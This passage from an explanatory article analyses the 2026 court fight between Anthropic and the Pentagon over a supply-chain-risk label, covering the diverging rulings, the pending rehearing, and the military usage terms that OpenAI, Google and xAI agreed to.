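The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin asked whether the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public during the contract dispute. In summarizing its ruling, the majority addressed the narrower question of whether the department had punished the company for supporting AI regulation, and said it had not. Each court could find support in Michael's memo, because he blamed both the contract terms and the company's behavior in the press. The outcome depends on whether the department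 would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, and there is no such company to compare.

The courts also differed on notice, though the events were similar. Anthropic learned of the exclusion on March 4 but did not receive the formal determination until March 19, after it had sued. The majority evidently thought this was prompt, and the 2018 law allows officials to delay notice in an emergency. Lin, however, found no emergency that would excuse the government from giving notice first.

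### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also warns that other American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

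The petition was still pending on November 20. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will take the case. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings for the executive, which is a short record for predicting a decision.

In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government would probably also appeal the August ruling.

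For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but the government cannot enforce Trump's ban across other agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. In March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

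Lin's first injunction led the administration to remove the labels covered by that case and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The government's lawyers had also backed away from Hegseth's broad order in court. They said contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department and, under a general license, to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

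### What other companies agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. The parts of the contract it published allow the models to be used for all lawful purposes but include limits similar to Anthropic's. For example, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

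OpenAI's limit on weapons mostly repeats the department's own rules. The company said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, which would give some protection if the department later loosened them. OpenAI also kept control of technical safeguards that run alongside its models, whereas Anthropic's limits were only contractual. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, written just after OpenAI took the business Anthropic had lost.

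Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that they might approve of one military strike and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that" (quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*). Techdirt treats the remark as surrender to Hegseth. But Amodei had also written that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The companies disagreed more about whether a supplier may rule out a whole category of lawful use than about individual operations.

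Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly agreed in April to allow its models to be used for any lawful government purpose. Its contract reportedly states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Some employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

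With these suppliers available, Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of certain uses but could not stop the military from pursuing them with another model. A contract holds the government to an outside standard only while it lasts, and the company that wrote the limits can also abandon them. In the month Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand, it dropped its promise to pause training when its security fell short. The EU's AI Act would not have imposed the two limits either, because it excludes military and national security uses. Congress could impose them on the department by law, whichever company supplied the model, but someone outside the department would still need access to its records to check that it complied.
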